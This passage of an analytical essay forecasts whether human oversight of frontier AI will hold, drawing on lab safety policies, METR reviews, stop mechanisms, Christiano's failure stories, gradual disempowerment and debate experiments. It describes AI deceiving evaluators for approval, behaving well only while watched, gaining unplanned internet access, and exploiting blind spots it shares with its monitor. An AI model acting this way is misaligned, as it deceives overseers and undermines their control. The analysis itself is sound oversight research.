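OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes separate safeguards for research, use by OpenAI's own staff and public release, and requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, went further in principle. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, a comprehensive argument from evidence of the kind that the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI admits that it has not reached that standard.

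People will almost certainly still make these decisions formally at the end of 2028, because the decisions are rare, expensive and public, and somebody has to answer for them. Most of the conditions that kept two pilots in the cockpit are present, but no law sets a minimum that every rival must meet. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed something like this in November 2026. Huxiu reports that he asked Congress to require a cooling-off period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a newly trained breakthrough model to develop the next one.

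It is much less certain that the people who decide will know enough to decide well. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a guide to Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, lists the three threats the report covers as misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. METR reviewed the misalignment section in October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk.

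This is more worrying than the headline conclusion suggests. If a model is safe mainly because it can't do very much, the company will need a better argument by the time a more capable one arrives. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR had already concluded that a different section of an earlier report, the February 2026 edition, did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low.

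Outside assessors, who don't benefit from a release, may help by giving a second opinion to the people who decide on it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced arrangements for METR and three other organisations to examine the company's models, safeguards and monitoring on site.

If agents run research continuously, the decision to train could also be spread across thousands of small training runs, and a review board would see only the few large runs at the end. By then, the important choices may already have been made in the small runs, to which the history of approvals fully applies.

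The forecast that people will keep the formal decision would be wrong if a leading laboratory released a model, or continued a major training run, on the result of an automated test without anyone signing off. There would be less reason to doubt their understanding if outside assessors with access to all the evidence published reviews concluding that it was strong enough to rule out serious misalignment in a highly capable model.

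### Stopping a system

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if Control Room goes down. This is a good design because the safeguard's failure causes a halt, whereas many older machines kept running when their alarms broke.

However, the 35 seconds start only when somebody decides. Anthropic's figures suggest that Claude Code sessions involve roughly one action every four or five seconds, so an agent would take about eight more actions in 35 seconds. If the person on duty first spent ten minutes investigating an alert, the agent would take about 140 actions, and a thousand agents working in parallel would take about 140,000. Wiener's warning that human criticism may come too late therefore applies mostly to the ten minutes of investigation. OpenAI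 has removed the person from one urgent case by making a training job stop automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

A company also has to be willing to stop. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. Anthropic had argued that summer that it did not need to pause as long as its safeguards held. OpenAI's pause is evidence that a laboratory will accept a delay to its research, but customers' products kept running.

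A system becomes harder to stop as more people depend on it. A mortgage lender that has dismissed most of its underwriters can switch off its software in a second, but then it can't lend. Laboratories will most likely keep the technical ability to stop models on their own computers, and perhaps improve it, but become more reluctant to use it on a product that hospitals and banks rely on. They will be much less able to stop a model that other people have downloaded.

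If a laboratory failed to stop its own models within the promised time, in an unannounced drill or a real incident, that would count against the optimistic half of this forecast. The pessimistic half would look wrong if a company shut down its main product for several days over a suspected fault, before any visible disaster and without a government order.

### Many reasonable steps

Separate forecasts can miss something that happens across all of them. AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described two versions of this in *What failure looks like* (2019).

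In his first story, machine learning makes people much better at getting whatever they can measure. The baker's bank wants to treat applicants fairly, but it can only measure complaints, so it trains its AI to reduce them. At first the AI does this by making better decisions. Later it finds that soothing letters reduce complaints more easily. The bank could correct this by choosing a better measure, but a more capable AI will find a way around that one too. If companies, newspapers and governments all work this way, people gradually lose the ability to notice that the results are not what they wanted, because the reports they rely on come from systems rewarded for favorable reports.

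His second story is about systems that learn to seek influence. Training rewards good behaviour, so a system that seeks influence has a reason to behave well while people are watching. Such systems might do useful work for years. Then a war or a natural disaster puts many of them under stress at once, some stop cooperating, and people discover they can't run the economy without the systems.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose influence over economies, states and cultures even if no AI seeks power and every decision along the way is reasonable. It argues that these institutions have served people fairly well partly because they needed people. Governments depend on citizens for taxes and soldiers, and firms depend on workers and customers. If AI does the work, institutions have less reason to respond to people, and as one becomes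 less responsive, it makes the others less responsive too. For instance, a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies will probably listen to those companies about AI regulation.

The history supports the first step in this argument quite well. Lenders, insurers and programmers handed over decisions for reasons that made sense to them. If an organisation gives up a tenth of its remaining decisions in each of ten rounds, people are left with about 35 percent of the decisions they started with, even though no single round looks dramatic.

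Part of Christiano's first story also has experimental support. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models on human approval, then gave people a few minutes per question to judge the answers. The training did not make the models much more accurate, but it made people accept wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming tasks.

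The later steps have less support. The calculation about ten rounds assumes that no new decisions appear, but people who stop making some decisions often start making others. The history also includes nothing like whole institutions ceasing to need people. Kulveit and colleagues extrapolate from institutions' current dependence on people to a world without it, a reasonable concern that is difficult to verify in advance.

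### What could preserve people's influence

One answer to the pessimists is that people move to higher-level decisions. Claude Code's users still make most of the planning decisions, and a government minister who drafts no letters has far more influence than the clerk who drafts them. But a minister depends on officials for information and can be misled by them. The minister is also one person, like the one loan officer in forty who goes on to write the lending rules. So this answer is better support for the claim that some people will keep influence over AI than for the claim that most people will, and Kulveit and colleagues are largely concerned with most people's influence.

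Automated checks may also protect people better than tired reviewers do. After Anthropic's test with planted commands, insisting on human approval of every command means choosing a worse safeguard for the sake of appearances. Still, a classifier preserves human influence only if people decide what it should block and can find out what it let through. If another model writes the rules and summarises the results, people have also handed over the decision about what to block.

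The most interesting reply is that AI can augment the overseer, which would apply Engelbart's programme to AI itself. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested one method in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They gave two AI debaters a story and a question with two possible answers, and each debater argued for a different one. The human judges could read only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted and a program verified. Judges who saw the debate were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for people who had only the question.

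This is encouraging because the judges knew much less than the debaters, as people overseeing advanced AI will. It also suggests that a false claim may be harder to defend than a true one when an equally capable opponent tries to expose it. If that holds for more capable models, overseers won't have to keep up with the models on their own, and oversight could improve as AI does.

The test conditions were favourable, though. The right answer was in the text, the quotations were reliable, and the debaters argued against each other. A dispute over whether to release a model has no such text to quote from, and the evidence may support several conclusions. The test also used models from 2023 and 2024. Debates take time to read, so they suit release decisions or important research results better than routine commands that may number a thousand a day.

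How worrying the pessimistic argument is depends largely on whether people can take decisions back from machines. Klarna and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia both did, to different degrees, because customers noticed the problems and suitable staff were still available. After a generation without junior programmers or loan officers, such staff might not be available.

### Where the comparison with older machines fails

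None of the earlier machines had aims that could conflict with their supervisors', so their errors fell wherever the rules or the data were weak. When XCON left out a cable, its engineers did not have to consider whether it had done so on purpose. A test of oversight proves less about a system that does have conflicting aims. Suppose a bank plants 100 bad loan recommendations and its officers catch 90, and the ten they miss all involve forged tax returns. If the software's real mistakes resemble the planted ones, the officers will catch about 90 percent of them. If the software aimed to get bad loans approved and had learned the officers' habits, it would always use forged tax returns, and the officers would catch none of them.

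Nobody has shown that current models pursue hidden aims in this way over long periods, but METR's review suggests that nobody can confidently rule it out. For systems that might pursue such aims, supervising people is a better precedent than supervising machines. Banks have dealt with dishonest employees for centuries by splitting duties, auditing without notice and making staff take holidays so that somebody else sees their files. Some of these methods carry over. Splitting duties may work less well between copies of one model, though, because they start with the same dispositions, whereas two bank clerks have to find each other and agree to cheat.

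Older failures were also mostly local, and somebody usually noticed them. A missing part held up one customer's computer, and a plane crash led to an investigation that made later flights safer. There were exceptions, such as the automated mortgage rules that pushed up house prices even though no single loan looked wrong. Such exceptions could become normal with advanced AI, because thousands of organisations use the same few models, and those models help to train their successors. An error could then appear everywhere at once, or pass from one model to the next before anybody found it. Oversight could not rely on learning from accidents, as aviation does, unless the first accident was survivable.

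Finally, a human reviewer and a machine usually made different mistakes, while an AI monitor may share the errors of the agent it checks. Suppose one in 10,000 of an agent's actions is harmful, and its monitor misses 10 percent of the harmful actions in a test built from commands that people invented. Based on that test, one action in 100,000 should be harmful and go undetected. But if the monitor shares enough of the agent's blind spots to miss half of the agent's own harmful actions, the true rate is five in 100,000, and the test would not have revealed the difference.

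These differences hardly affect the forecasts about approvals and review, which rest on how people behave. But they make it riskier to rely on whatever replaces those people, and they leave the forecast about stopping a system with the least historical support. Keeping some human reviewers because their errors are independent of the monitors' would be a sensible precaution if the reviewers caught what the monitors missed, but in Anthropic's experiment they hardly ever did.
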